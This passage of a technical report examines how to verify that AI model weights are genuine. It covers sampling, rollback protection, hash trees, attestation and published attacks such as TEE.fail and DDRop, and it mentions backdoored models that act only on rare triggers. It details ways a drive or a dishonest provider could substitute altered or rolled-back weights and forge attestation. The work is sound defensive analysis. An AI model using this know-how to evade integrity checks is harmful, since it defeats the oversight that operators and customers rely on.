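With 1% of the blocks altered, 460 samples find the problem 99% of the time. They amount to less than 2 megabytes, and the number stays the same however large the file is. But an attacker can alter far fewer blocks. The 140-gigabyte file has about 34.2 million of them, which gives these results:

| Altered blocks | Chance that 460 samples find one | Samples needed for a 99% chance |
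|---|---|---|
| 341,797 (1%) | 99% | about 460 |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | about 157,000, or 0.6 GB |
| 1 | about 1 in 74,000 | 33.8 million, or 99% of the file |

Even accidental damage can be too small for this method to detect reliably. In the study of Network Appliance disks, the median affected disk had three bad blocks. If a weight file had three bad blocks, checking 460 samples would find one of them in about one of every 25,000 attempts.

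A suspect drive causes a more serious problem because it can violate the formula's assumption that each block is either altered or genuine before sampling starts. Firmware with both versions of a block can choose which one to return after it receives the request. Random reads of single blocks look very different from loading a model, so the firmware could return genuine blocks for the random reads and altered ones when the model is loaded. The chance of detection is then zero, however many samples the host takes.

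The formula does apply if the host first loads the weights into private memory and samples them there. But by then the slow read is done and several cores can hash the whole file in seconds, so there's little reason to check only a sample.

### Proofs of possession and retrievability

Cryptographers have developed more sophisticated spot checks for files stored with a remote provider. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007), the customer computes a secret-keyed tag for each block and uploads the tags with the file. Later, the customer picks blocks at random and challenges the provider to prove it still has them. The provider combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof, which the customer can check without downloading the blocks. The figure of 460 samples for 1% damage comes from this paper.

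*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) addresses damage too small for sampling to find. The customer adds error-correction data to the file, encrypts it and hides random check values, called sentinels, which the provider can't distinguish from the rest of the file. The customer later asks for a few sentinels at a time. If the provider has lost much of the file, it has probably lost some of the sentinels too, and the error-correction data can repair smaller losses.

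A customer can use these schemes to check that a provider still has an old checkpoint or a backup of the weights. They detect large losses without a download of hundreds of gigabytes, and the second scheme also lets the customer recover from small losses.

Neither scheme shows which model a server will load. A drive can use W to answer every challenge and then return W′ to the model server, as in the earlier exchange with a fresh random number.

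### Sampling a running model

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) samples the model in memory while it is running. It is for makers of phones and similar devices who want to prevent resellers from replacing the installed model with an unauthorised one. The manufacturer adds a watermark to each layer of the model, a pattern of around 20 bits that appears in the layer's output for certain secret inputs. While the model generates text, an enclave, a protected area isolated by the hardware, repeatedly copies in a few random layers and checks their watermarks.

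For a model with 36 layers, the enclave checks four layers after every 100 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model generates). If an attacker has altered four layers, one check misses all of them about 61% of the time. The chance of missing them in all ten checks over 1,000 tokens is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%. With only one altered layer, the chance of missing it in all ten checks rises to about 31%, and it takes 40 checks, or 4,000 tokens, to bring this below 1%. The system can therefore stop a tampered model only after it has produced some output.

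A watermark is also a weaker check than a hash, because it only tests how a layer responds to a few inputs. In one experiment, the researchers retrained four of the 32 layers in a version of Llama 3, and all four failed the check. They didn't report testing an attack that changes only a handful of weights, which might leave all 20 bits intact. A hash of each layer would detect any change to finished weights.

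AttestLLM slowed text generation by 8 to 9% on average. Its tests used a small ARM computer and models with up to 15 billion parameters, so the slowdown on a data-centre GPU could be quite different.

The system trusts the enclave, the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that controls virtual machines. The hypervisor monitors the memory holding the running model and blocks the model if that memory changes. It also ensures that the layers sent to the enclave come from the model generating text. Otherwise, an attacker could run one model and submit another for checking, just as a drive can return one file to the hashing program and another to the model server.

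## How can a verifier tell current data from an old valid copy?

The host has to remember which version is the latest and keep that record where the drive cannot rewrite it. An old copy is genuine data, so its hashes, MACs and signatures still match. The record can be small, because a 32-byte root hash can identify one version of a drive's entire contents. But the record has to survive a restart, and the host has to update it whenever the data change.

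### Yesterday's checkpoint

Take again the training run that overwrites one 140-gigabyte checkpoint with another on a drive that keeps the old blocks. Yesterday's checkpoint, C₁, has root hash r₁, and today's, C₂, has root hash r₂. After a crash, the training program asks for the latest checkpoint:

1. The drive returns the blocks of C₁ with yesterday's MAC tags. The host's key hasn't changed, so every tag matches.
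2. The drive returns yesterday's hash tree, and every block leads up to r₁.
3. The drive returns yesterday's manifest, which lists r₁ and carries a valid signature.
4. The program resumes training from C₁.

Only a comparison with r₂ would reveal that C₁ is out of date. The host has r₂ in memory while the host is running, but a training program mostly reads checkpoints after a failure, when the contents of that memory have been lost. C₁ probably contains its own step number, but this helps only if someone knows which step the run had reached. The run's logs could show that, but if they are on the same drive, the firmware can roll them back too.

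This rollback wastes a day of computing. It could also undo a particular stage of training, such as one meant to remove a dangerous behaviour, although staff watching the run might notice the repeated work.

Rolling back a single block can also do harm. For example, a drive could return an old file-system record that restores a file's old permissions, letting someone read it after their access was revoked (Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2024, *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks*).

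### Where to keep the latest root

The host can store r₂ itself in a trusted place, or it can keep only a version counter there, which must never go backwards. With a counter, the host authenticates a record containing the version number and the root hash, and stores it on the untrusted drive. It later accepts the record only if the record's version number equals the counter.

Either way, the host needs very little trusted storage. In the 2017 paper *dm-x*, Chakraborti, Jain and colleagues described a writable version of dm-verity that needs 64 bytes, half for the root hash and half for a secret key. They suggest keeping both in a place such as a USB stick, a network service or a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers.

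| Where the record is | What an attacker has to defeat | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in the processor or TPM | the chip or its reset procedure | limited updates; replacing the hardware loses the value |
| A second drive or USB stick | that device's firmware | one more device to trust |
| Remote service | the service or its signing key | the host can't safely resume while the service is unreachable |
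| Group of machines | several or all of them, depending on the design | enough of them must be running |
| Replay-protected memory on the suspect drive | the drive's firmware | no protection against that firmware |

#### Counters in the processor or TPM

Intel's SGX processor feature isolates small programs in enclaves. Intel offered these enclaves counters, partly to protect stored data from replay, in which an attacker substitutes an old valid copy for the current one. According to *Speicher* (2019), which describes a storage system for such enclaves, the counters are extremely slow and wear out within a couple of days.

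Intel's *Monotonic Counters* gives the limits for another Intel system, which runs small trusted applications. To reduce flash wear, each application can increment or reset its counter at most 100 times before it has to wait for a restart or until 24 hours after the last change. A training run that saved a checkpoint every ten minutes and incremented the counter each time would reach this limit in less than 17 hours.

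On this system, a factory reset erases the counter's value, and on some platforms so does removing the coin battery. Some platforms without such a battery don't protect the counter from replay. Replacing a motherboard would presumably also lose any counter built into it. After the counter is lost, the host rejects all data, including old copies, because no stored record matches the new value. Someone then has to tell the host which version is current, and if they rely on the suspect drive to determine that, the rollback succeeds.

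TPMs also store their data in flash. Song, Mamouras and colleagues (2020), in *The Design and Implementation of a Verified File System*, point out that a TPM receives few writes in ordinary use, so saving a new root hash after every disk write could wear it out. They suggest adding a dedicated flash chip, which would also have room for a history of root hashes. Their prototype only simulates the TPM and keeps the root hashes on a different disk.

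Updating the trusted record also limits write speed. If each update took 5 milliseconds, a host that updated the record after every write could make only 200 writes per second. This would be far too slow for a database, but it wouldn't matter for a checkpoint saved every ten minutes.

#### Other machines

A host that keeps the latest root on a remote service should send a fresh random number with each query and require a signed answer that includes it. Otherwise, someone on the network could replay an old answer.

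Processors on several machines can help one another remember the latest state, as in *ROTE* (Matetic, 2017). An attacker can defeat this scheme only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. Matetic criticises SGX's counters for poor performance and limited security guarantees, and *ROTE* performs significantly better than designs based on a single machine's permanent memory. The approach suits a GPU cluster, which already has many machines, but they should not all share one power supply or one administrator.

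An attacker can also roll back the machines in the group. Chockler and Gotsman note that an enclave protects a program only while it is running. Once the power is off, an attacker can replace the program's saved data with an older version. A machine that restarts should therefore get the latest root from the others before it answers queries.

#### Replay-protected memory on the drive

Some flash devices have a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a small area for data such as counters. The host and the device share a secret key. To write, the host sends the data, the device's current write count and a MAC over both. The device checks the count and the MAC, then increments the count. To read, the host sends a random number, and the device returns the data and that number with a MAC. Intel's list of platforms protected against replay includes those that use an RPMB.

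This works against host malware that doesn't have the key, and against someone who records and replays messages between the host and the device. It doesn't work against the device's firmware, which uses the same key to authenticate its replies. Compromised firmware can return r₁, include the current random number and produce a valid MAC. This puts the drive's firmware back in the trusted computing base, from which the hash tree had removed it. An operator could use the RPMB of a different device, but would then have to trust that device's firmware.

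### The cost of updating a tree on every write

A writable hash tree needs a new root after each change. A one-terabyte drive has about 268 million blocks of 4 kilobytes. In a binary tree, where each node combines two hashes, writing to any block changes 28 hashes on the way to the root.

Burke and colleagues measured how much the tree slows a fast solid-state drive. Writing 32 kilobytes took about 60 microseconds, and updating the tree took about 150 microseconds more, even for a volume of only one gigabyte, whose tree has 18 levels. The write covered eight blocks, and the software updated the tree for one block at a time. Compared with encryption alone, the tree reduced throughput by nearly 60% on a 16-megabyte volume and by 75% on a 4-terabyte one.

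Reads take much less work than writes because the host can stop at the first hash it has already checked, as with fs-verity. A write changes every hash up to the root.

Wider trees have fewer levels, but each update hashes more data per level. With 128 hashes per node, as in fs-verity, a one-terabyte drive needs only four levels, but an update must hash 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 bytes, compared with 28 × 64 = 1,792 bytes in the binary tree. Consistent with this, Burke and colleagues found that binary trees performed best.

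They reduced the work by placing frequently used blocks closer to the root. If block i receives a fraction fᵢ of the accesses and is dᵢ levels below the root, the average number of hashes per access is:

Σ fᵢ × dᵢ

Giving frequently accessed blocks short paths in the tree is like giving common symbols short codes in data compression. If the access rates are known in advance, Huffman's compression algorithm gives the best possible tree. In practice they aren't, so the researchers' dynamic Merkle trees rearrange themselves while the drive is in use. The root still depends on every block, so this doesn't weaken the check. These trees were up to 2.2 times faster than earlier designs and reached more than 85% of the throughput of the best possible tree.

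Even with dynamic trees, throughput was 67% lower than with encryption alone in a later test by Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues (2025). *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* reports about 200 megabytes per second on a one-terabyte volume. The test was demanding, with 99% writes, most of them to a small share of the blocks.

### Delaying the updates without delaying the checks

Some systems save time by returning data first and checking them later in large batches. A program can then act on old data before the check fails. Burke and colleagues found that batching became noticeably faster only with more than 100,000 blocks per batch. At that size, data remained unverified for an average of 800 milliseconds after the program received them, and with a million blocks, for an average of 8 seconds. They note that FastVer, which uses this approach, has batches of 4 million requests.

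Partially asynchronous integrity checking delays updates to the tree but checks every read immediately. When a program writes a block, the host computes a new MAC, adds it to a queue in protected memory and sends the data to the drive. A background task later moves the MAC from the queue into the tree. If a program reads the block before then, the host compares it with the MAC in the queue. The host can detect if the drive returns an older version, because the latest MAC is always in either the queue or the tree.

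The method gives two guarantees:

- **Reads.** While the system is running, a read returns the most recently written version of a block, or the check fails.
- **Writes.** After a crash, the system recovers the latest state that the program had reason to consider permanently saved, or the check fails.

The write guarantee depends on the flush, the command programs use to make sure their data is permanently saved. The host doesn't report a flush as complete until it has emptied the queue, computed the new root and stored it with a tamper-resistant counter. Without this wait, an attacker who controlled the machine's scheduling could delay the background task indefinitely, then cause a crash and return the drive to its initial state.

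A crash loses any updates made since the last flush. If a program flushes after every 1,000 writes of 32 kilobytes, it can lose about 32 megabytes. This risk already exists with an ordinary drive, so the method doesn't make crashes worse.

The reported gain of up to 5.5 times over dynamic trees was measured with 256-kilobyte writes. The gain was about 2.5 times in most other write-heavy tests, and there was none on read-heavy workloads. With at least 1,000 writes between flushes, throughput was more than 85% of that with encryption alone. The researchers simulated storing the root with a 5-millisecond pause, so a counter that takes longer would reduce these gains. Their system stops if the data fail the check after a crash, and it can't guarantee recovery.

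### Real crashes and faked ones

A crash can leave data on the drive that don't match the trusted record. If the host records the new root, r₂, before the drive has saved the new data, a power failure can leave only the old data, which the host would then reject. If the host waits to record r₂ until the drive has saved the new data, a crash between the two steps can leave new data that don't match the old root still in the trusted record.

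Song and colleagues' file system, IFSCQ, saves the new root hash before committing a change and keeps the previous one. After a crash, it accepts the drive's contents if they match either hash. IFSCQ also has a machine-checked proof that it stops when the drive returns a bad block.

A malicious drive can fake a crash to discard the latest change. IFSCQ can't distinguish a faked crash from a real one, but the drive can go back only one step.

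The proof assumes that the drive behaves correctly during recovery, on the grounds that an attacker has little reason to interfere then. That assumption seems optimistic for firmware that can also exploit software bugs. The proof also uses idealised models of the hash function and the TPM, and the researchers didn't verify the code that replaces those models when the system runs.

dm-x uses a journal. Before writing data, it records each block's old and new hashes on the drive. After a crash, it compares each block with both hashes and updates the tree to match. A chain of MACs protects the journal, and dm-x periodically saves the latest MAC in trusted storage.

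The firmware can still delete recent journal entries. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that this has the same effect as losing power before the data reach the drive, and that saving the MAC more often limits the loss. dm-x reduced performance by about 6 to 35% on local drives, but the reduction was negligible on Amazon's network storage, where the network was the bottleneck.

### Showing different histories to different machines

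Machines often share storage. A training server might save checkpoints there for an evaluation server to test, and malicious storage could hide new checkpoints from the evaluation server while still showing them to the training server. dm-x doesn't address this because it assumes that only one machine uses a volume at a time.

*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn et al., 2004) describes a file system designed for this situation. In the simplest version, each machine signs every operation, including reads, along with the complete history before it. If the storage hides one machine's change from another, the two machines sign different histories, and neither history is a continuation of the other. Either machine will then detect the attack if it sees a later operation by the other, so the storage must keep hiding each machine's later operations from the other to avoid detection.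 This property is called fork consistency.

Sending complete histories would take too much bandwidth, so SUNDR uses hash trees and a list of version numbers instead. Suppose the training server A has performed two operations and the evaluation server B one, which gives the list (A2, B1). A saves a checkpoint and signs (A3, B1). The storage doesn't show B this update, so B reads the old checkpoint and signs (A2, B2). If the storage shows both servers the same history, one list is always at least as high as the other in every position. Here each list is higher in one position, which proves that the storage showed them different histories.

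If A saves a checkpoint and goes offline, the storage can still discard it, and B has no way of knowing that it existed. Li and colleagues say that no system can do better without a trusted party online. They suggest having a simple machine update one file every five seconds. Anyone who sees a fresh update knows that the storage cannot have separated them from other users for more than five seconds. Machines can also compare their latest operations directly over the network, which is easy in a GPU cluster.

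*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) applies a similar guarantee to programs running in enclaves. Its protocol also notifies a machine when a chosen number of other machines, such as a majority, have acknowledged that machine's operation.

### Protecting training checkpoints

A host can write each training checkpoint as a new file and build its hash tree once, so the tree doesn't need to change with every write. For 140 gigabytes, this means hashing the 269,134 hash blocks calculated earlier. Updating all four levels of the tree after writing each of the 34 million data blocks would mean hashing a hash block about 137 million times.

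The order of the steps then matters:

1. The host computes r₂ while C₂ is still in its memory.
2. It writes C₂ without overwriting C₁, flushes the drive and reads C₂ back to check it.
3. It saves r₂ and a higher version number in the trusted place.
4. It deletes C₁, or keeps it as a backup.

A crash before step 3 leaves r₁ as the latest root, so the run resumes from C₁ and loses the work done since C₁. After step 3, the host rejects C₁ as out of date. The host never has to accept two roots at once, so the drive can't get C₁ accepted by faking a crash after step 3.

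The drive can still make C₂ unreadable. The operator would then have to choose between stopping the run and going back to C₁, which may be what the attacker wants. Saving a second copy of C₂ on a different make of drive makes this attack harder. The software also shouldn't fall back to an older checkpoint automatically.

Large runs often save a checkpoint in pieces from many machines. One root hash has to cover all the pieces, because otherwise the storage could combine yesterday's version of one piece with today's version of the rest. Training teams also sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint on purpose, for example when training becomes unstable. They can save the old root under a higher version number, so the counter never has to go backwards.

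### Withdrawing a model version

The approved version of a model can change, even though each finished set of weights stays the same. Suppose a developer signs version 1 of a model, finds that it gives dangerous answers to certain requests, and replaces it with version 2. The signature on version 1 remains valid, so a drive that kept the old file can return it to a server that checks only the signature.

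Burke and colleagues describe the same problem with virtual machine images, the files that cloud machines start from. An attacker who supplies an old image brings back security flaws that a later version had fixed. The researchers suggest checking at startup that the image is current.

As with any substituted model, the simplest defence is for the server to require one exact root hash, in this case version 2's. An operator with many models might instead store a minimum version number for each one. Withdrawals are rare, so even a counter limited to 100 changes between restarts would be enough. But an operator can't use a minimum version number to withdraw version 3 while leaving version 2 in use.

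A signed list of approved versions can handle this case, but the list also needs protection from rollback. The developer can set each list to expire after, say, a day, so that servers stop accepting old ones. The server then needs a trustworthy clock and regular access to new lists. A server without a network connection would have to stop loading the model when its list expired or risk using a withdrawn version.

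## What can attestation of drives and machines establish?

Attestation can show which firmware a drive loaded or which software a machine started with, but not that the drive returned the right data. Approved firmware may have bugs, and an attacker may take it over while it is running. Attesting the host is more useful because it can show a remote customer that the machine checks every block of weights against a particular root hash. But that evidence depends on a signing key inside the hardware, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers found several ways to steal such keys or forge attestation reports.

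### How attestation works

Drives, servers and GPUs all follow much the same steps:

1. At power-on, the chip runs code that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware and that nobody can change later.
2. This code begins a measured boot, in which each stage hashes the next before running it. The recorded hash is called a measurement.
3. The verifier, who may be an operator or a customer, sends a fresh random number.
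4. Protected hardware signs the measurements and the random number with a key that ordinary software can't read.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates from the key to the manufacturer, and compares the measurements with reference values for approved software.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report as:

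σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is the hardware's secret key and the nonce is the verifier's random number. Without the nonce, a machine that had since loaded different software could send an old report.

On a machine with a TPM, the chip keeps the measurements in a register that software can add to but can't set. For each new stage, the chip computes:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(stage))

The symbol ‖ means concatenation. If an attacker replaces the boot loader, the preceding boot stage records the altered loader's hash in the register before running it. The altered loader can then only add more hashes, so it would have to break the hash function to bring the register to the approved value.

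The random number shows that the signature is new, but the measurement may be old. A server that has been running for a month can sign a report today about software it measured a month ago. If an attacker took over that software last week, the report would look the same. This is another check-then-use gap, and it lasts until the next restart.

### Attesting a drive

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages for attesting a device. The host requests the drive's certificates, sends a random number and requests signed measurements. The messages can also travel over a server's management bus, so a separate management chip can query the drive before the operating system starts.

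SPDM lets the manufacturer decide how the drive measures its firmware. On a controller like the Phison S11, whose boot code checks firmware only with a CRC, altered firmware could report the hash of the genuine version. The standard also allows devices to return unsigned measurements, which are no better evidence than a health report.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the Trusted Computing Group, addresses this weakness. Each chip holds a secret, U. At startup, fixed code hashes the firmware F and computes a new secret, for example as:

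C = HMAC(U, H(F))

The fixed code passes C to the firmware and blocks access to U until the next restart. The drive derives its attestation key from C. Altered firmware F′ receives a different secret, so its key is different too. It can't compute F's key because it never has access to U. This would largely solve the problem that Kaspersky's researchers described, in which the only report on a drive's firmware came from the firmware itself.

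Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that makes the first measurement. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began the project, which builds on DICE. The circuit designs and fixed code are public, so outsiders can look for mistakes without reverse-engineering a chip. They can't tell from the design whether a factory followed it when making a particular chip. A related design for storage, OCP L.O.C.K., keeps a self-encrypting drive's keys away from the controller's main firmware. This protects confidentiality, but the firmware still controls which block the drive returns.

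Manufacturers list SPDM as a feature of some recent data-centre drives. It is less clear how many drives contain Caliptra, which a manufacturer has to build into the controller and can't add through a firmware update. A buyer can't tell from "SPDM support" on a data sheet whether fixed code measures the firmware, whether the drive signs the measurement, or whether the manufacturer publishes reference values for each firmware release. Without reference values, an operator can tell only that a drive's firmware has changed, which may mean that someone installed an update. A RAID card needs its own attestation, because it can change data from drives that have all passed attestation.

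### From approved firmware to correct data

Suppose a drive proves that it loaded firmware F, and F is on the operator's approved list. The drive can still return the wrong data for any of these reasons:

- **F has a flaw.** The lost writes that Bairavasundaram and colleagues described came from disks running their manufacturers' own firmware. A drive with the same fault would pass attestation and return an old checkpoint.
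- **An attacker takes over F after the measurement.** F is still the firmware that the drive loaded, so the report doesn't change. With DICE, the attacker might also copy F's attestation key, install F′ and have it answer later challenges with the copied key. The operator would have to remove F from the approved list to stop this.
- **F was malicious when the operator approved it.** Someone at the manufacturer, or an intruder in its build system, could add the malicious code before the manufacturer publishes the reference value. Attestation would then confirm that every drive is running the malicious version.

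An attacker can also leave a genuine drive in place and put another device between it and the host. The added device passes the attestation messages to the drive but alters the data the drive sends back. Attesting the drive once at startup doesn't prevent this, so the host and drive have to use the attested key to set up a protected connection and send the data over it.

Even so, attestation makes most of the attacks described earlier harder:

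| Route to a malicious drive | Would attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Install altered firmware through the normal update process | Yes, if fixed code measures the firmware |
| Rewrite the firmware chip with physical access | Yes, on the same condition |
| Put an attacker's own device in place of the drive | Yes, unless the device can pass challenges to a genuine drive |
| Sign altered firmware with the manufacturer's stolen key | Yes, if the operator compares exact hashes from a separate source |
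| Exploit a bug in genuine firmware while it runs | No |

The eNVMe device, for example, would have no certificate from a drive manufacturer. An operator who rents out servers could attest each drive between customers to detect whether the last customer had replaced its firmware. The remaining attackers would need a working exploit for an approved firmware version, access to the manufacturer, or equipment that relays messages. Far fewer people have any of these than have had administrator rights on the server.

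Drive attestation adds little to integrity when the host already checks the weights against a hash tree. It matters more when the host doesn't check the data, such as when weights go straight to the GPU, or when the host relies on a replay-protected counter inside the drive.

### Modelwrap: attesting the host that checks the weights

Customers who use a model over the internet can't inspect the server, so they might receive answers from a smaller or altered model without knowing. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, built a system called Modelwrap to let customers check for this.

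Ordinary attestation of the enclave isn't enough, because it covers the software at launch and the server loads the weights from storage afterwards. Modelwrap includes two things in the launch measurement: the root hash of the weights and the software that enforces it. It works like this:

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the site's checksums and puts them in a read-only volume, arranged so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same result.
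2. It builds a dm-verity hash tree over the volume and publishes the root hash.
3. The operator puts the root hash on the kernel command line of a confidential virtual machine. The processor's measurement covers this line as well as the kernel.
4. The virtual machine opens the volume with dm-verity, which enforces the root hash on every read.
5. The client requests an attestation report and compares its measurement with the one expected for that software and root hash.

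The measurement has to include the kernel as well as the root hash, because an operator could otherwise put the approved root hash on the command line of a kernel that ignores it. Someone also has to examine the approved software, since a measured program could still load a second model from the network or forward requests to another server.

Tinfoil assumes that a malicious hypervisor may change the disk after a separate signature check. If it did, dm-verity would catch the change the next time the system read the altered data.

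A confidential virtual machine normally keeps the drive out of its protected memory as well. The drive writes to a shared buffer, and the kernel copies the data into protected memory before hashing it, like the private copy recommended earlier. Newer processors can give an attested device direct access to protected memory. This avoids the copy, but security then depends on the drive's firmware again.

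Tinfoil tested models from 549 megabytes to 554 gigabytes. It reports that the hash tree adds about 0.8% to storage, which agrees with the calculation for fs-verity. Preparing the largest model, Kimi K2, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but this is needed only once per version. Loading from a fast NVMe drive with an empty cache took about 80% longer with verification. Tinfoil expects the hashing improvements in Linux 6.19 to reduce the delay.

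Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity neither affects speed nor protects them, so the client also needs evidence about the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, its recent GPUs have a signing key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. NVIDIA's attestation service checks a signed report from the GPU along with measurements from the processor, usually once at startup. The operator can withhold the weights' decryption key until this check passes.

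Modelwrap also works for private models. A developer can publish the root hash without the weights, so customers can check that the model hasn't changed, but not how the developer made it. The exact root hash also prevents the rollback described earlier, as long as the client knows which version is current.

### Hashing the weights once at startup

An enclave can instead hash the weights itself and report the result. Duddu and He do this in their Trusted Model Environment, a system for running language models on several parties' private data. The system computes a SHA-256 hash of the weights at startup and reuses it for every later request. The report has this form:

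σ_M = Sign_sk(Hash(weights), nonce)

The enclave also signs a statement for each answer that links the model, the instructions, the input and the output. To save time, it creates a signing key in its own memory, gets the hardware to attest the key once, and reuses the key for later statements. A client can learn from Modelwrap's root hash which weights a server can load, while these statements tie a particular answer to the model that produced it.

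The main risk is the second read discussed earlier, which happens if the enclave hashes the file and then loads it from the drive again. Duddu and He address this problem for input data by hashing the copy in protected memory and checking data too large for that memory against the recorded hash on each access. The weights need the same treatment. The researchers used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave the virtual machine 128 gigabytes of memory, so a complete private copy would have fitted easily. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters might not fit.

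In Modelwrap, reading a wrong block fails. The Trusted Model Environment would instead compute and sign the hash of the altered weights, and the verifier would have to compare it with the expected hash to detect the change. A client that skipped this comparison would get a valid signature on the wrong model.

### Checking claims before release

Some organisations use "attestation" more broadly, for any signed statement about how someone made or tested a piece of software. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks such statements before a model enters a trusted environment.

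The statements might list the training data, code, software versions and security scans. Each statement is tied to a hash of the model, so nobody can attach a true statement about one model to a different file. The gate checks the signatures, scans for file formats that can run code, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In one example, a team downloads a model that has no signer's identity and uses a format that allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing.

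A gate can catch problems that a hash tree can't, because a hash tree will protect even a malicious model if the model's root hash is on the approved list. But the gate depends on the signers being truthful, since a signature on a false statement is still valid. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files can't reliably find subtle backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger. Their position paper includes a plan for testing but no results yet on how many bad models the gate would stop.

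The gate also finishes before deployment, so it leaves the same gap between checking and loading as a separate signature check does. The designs work better together, with the gate approving the root hash and dm-verity enforcing it in an attested machine.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

Enclaves protect a program's memory by encrypting it. On server processors, the encryption usually depends only on the key, the data and the memory address, so writing the same data to the same address produces the same encrypted value. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks published in 2025. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

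Intel's older enclaves for personal computers protected memory better than its server enclaves do. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up some of that protection to increase the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Server enclaves lost the protection against replay, so the processor can't always tell whether memory has returned the latest data. A machine that is supposed to detect a rolled-back drive may therefore fail to detect that its own memory has been rolled back.

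Battering RAM exploited this on servers with DDR4 memory. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the researchers recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while starting a malicious one. AMD's security processor then attested the malicious machine as genuine.

TEE.fail extended this type of attack to the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. By watching encrypted memory traffic, they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. On AMD machines, they extracted a signing key from a program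 inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key.

The attacker needs both physical access and control of the operating system. According to a report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack takes three minutes.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheaper device, with parts costing $159. The device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data that still decrypt correctly. On Intel's TDX, the researchers started their own backdoored virtual machine, replaced its recorded launch measurement with a trusted machine's, and obtained a valid report. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's system is more limited and that a simple software patch isn't feasible.

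#### Attacks that need no physical access

Physical security doesn't stop every forgery. AMD ties its attestation keys to the firmware version through a chain of hashes. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret s₂₅₅ and computes:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version 5 receives the secret s₅. It can hash s₅ to compute s₄ and the secrets for earlier versions, but it can't reverse the hash to get s₆. An attacker who takes over old firmware should therefore be unable to pretend that the machine runs a newer version.

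Attestation fails if someone gets the root secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack depended on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. But part of that earlier flaw is in the chip's first-stage boot code, which attestation requires to be immutable, so no update can fix it.

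Shen and Qin suggest mixing a hash of the firmware into the key, as DICE does. Altered firmware would then get the wrong key even with an approved version number. But AMD would lose its current way of supporting rollbacks and could no longer issue several releases under one security version.

Another software attack, XCA's *Mior* (2026), redirects some of the AMD security processor's memory accesses to a device that the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, but important protections remain off, so a malicious hypervisor can change a virtual machine's memory or forge valid reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports it alongside Skyfall, which also exposes data from these machines.

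| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | an interposer on DDR4 memory and control of the host | a malicious AMD virtual machine passes as a legitimate one |
| TEE.fail | an interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the operating system | a stolen Intel key can sign any report |
| DDRop | an interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the host | a malicious Intel virtual machine passes as a legitimate one |
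| Root secret extraction | control of an EPYC Milan host and its firmware | forged reports for any firmware version |
| Mior | control of the AMD host's software | forged reports that pass verification |

#### The vendors' replies

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the attack doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

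Intel recommends a stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, as additional protection against interposers. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this setting would prevent attackers from using DDRop to tamper with other customers' virtual machines, but that an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine, which is what a dishonest model provider would want to do.

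AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists firmware updates for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the security processor, even though AMD considers this attack out of scope. The weakness behind TEE.fail is harder to fix because the encryption is part of the processor's hardware.

The vendors' position makes sense for an operator that attests its own servers in a guarded building, but less so for customers who use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator. *DDRop* lists rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as possible routes to access. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes a security expert named Moore, who was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point."

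### What a stolen key does to the guarantee

Consider a dishonest provider with an attestation key stolen from one genuine machine. A client expects a server that enforces the root hash of W:

1. The provider runs W′ on an ordinary server, with no enclave and no dm-verity.
2. The client sends a fresh random number.
3. The provider writes a report with that number and the approved measurement, which covers W's root hash, and signs it with the stolen key.
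4. The signature, random number and measurement all pass the client's checks.

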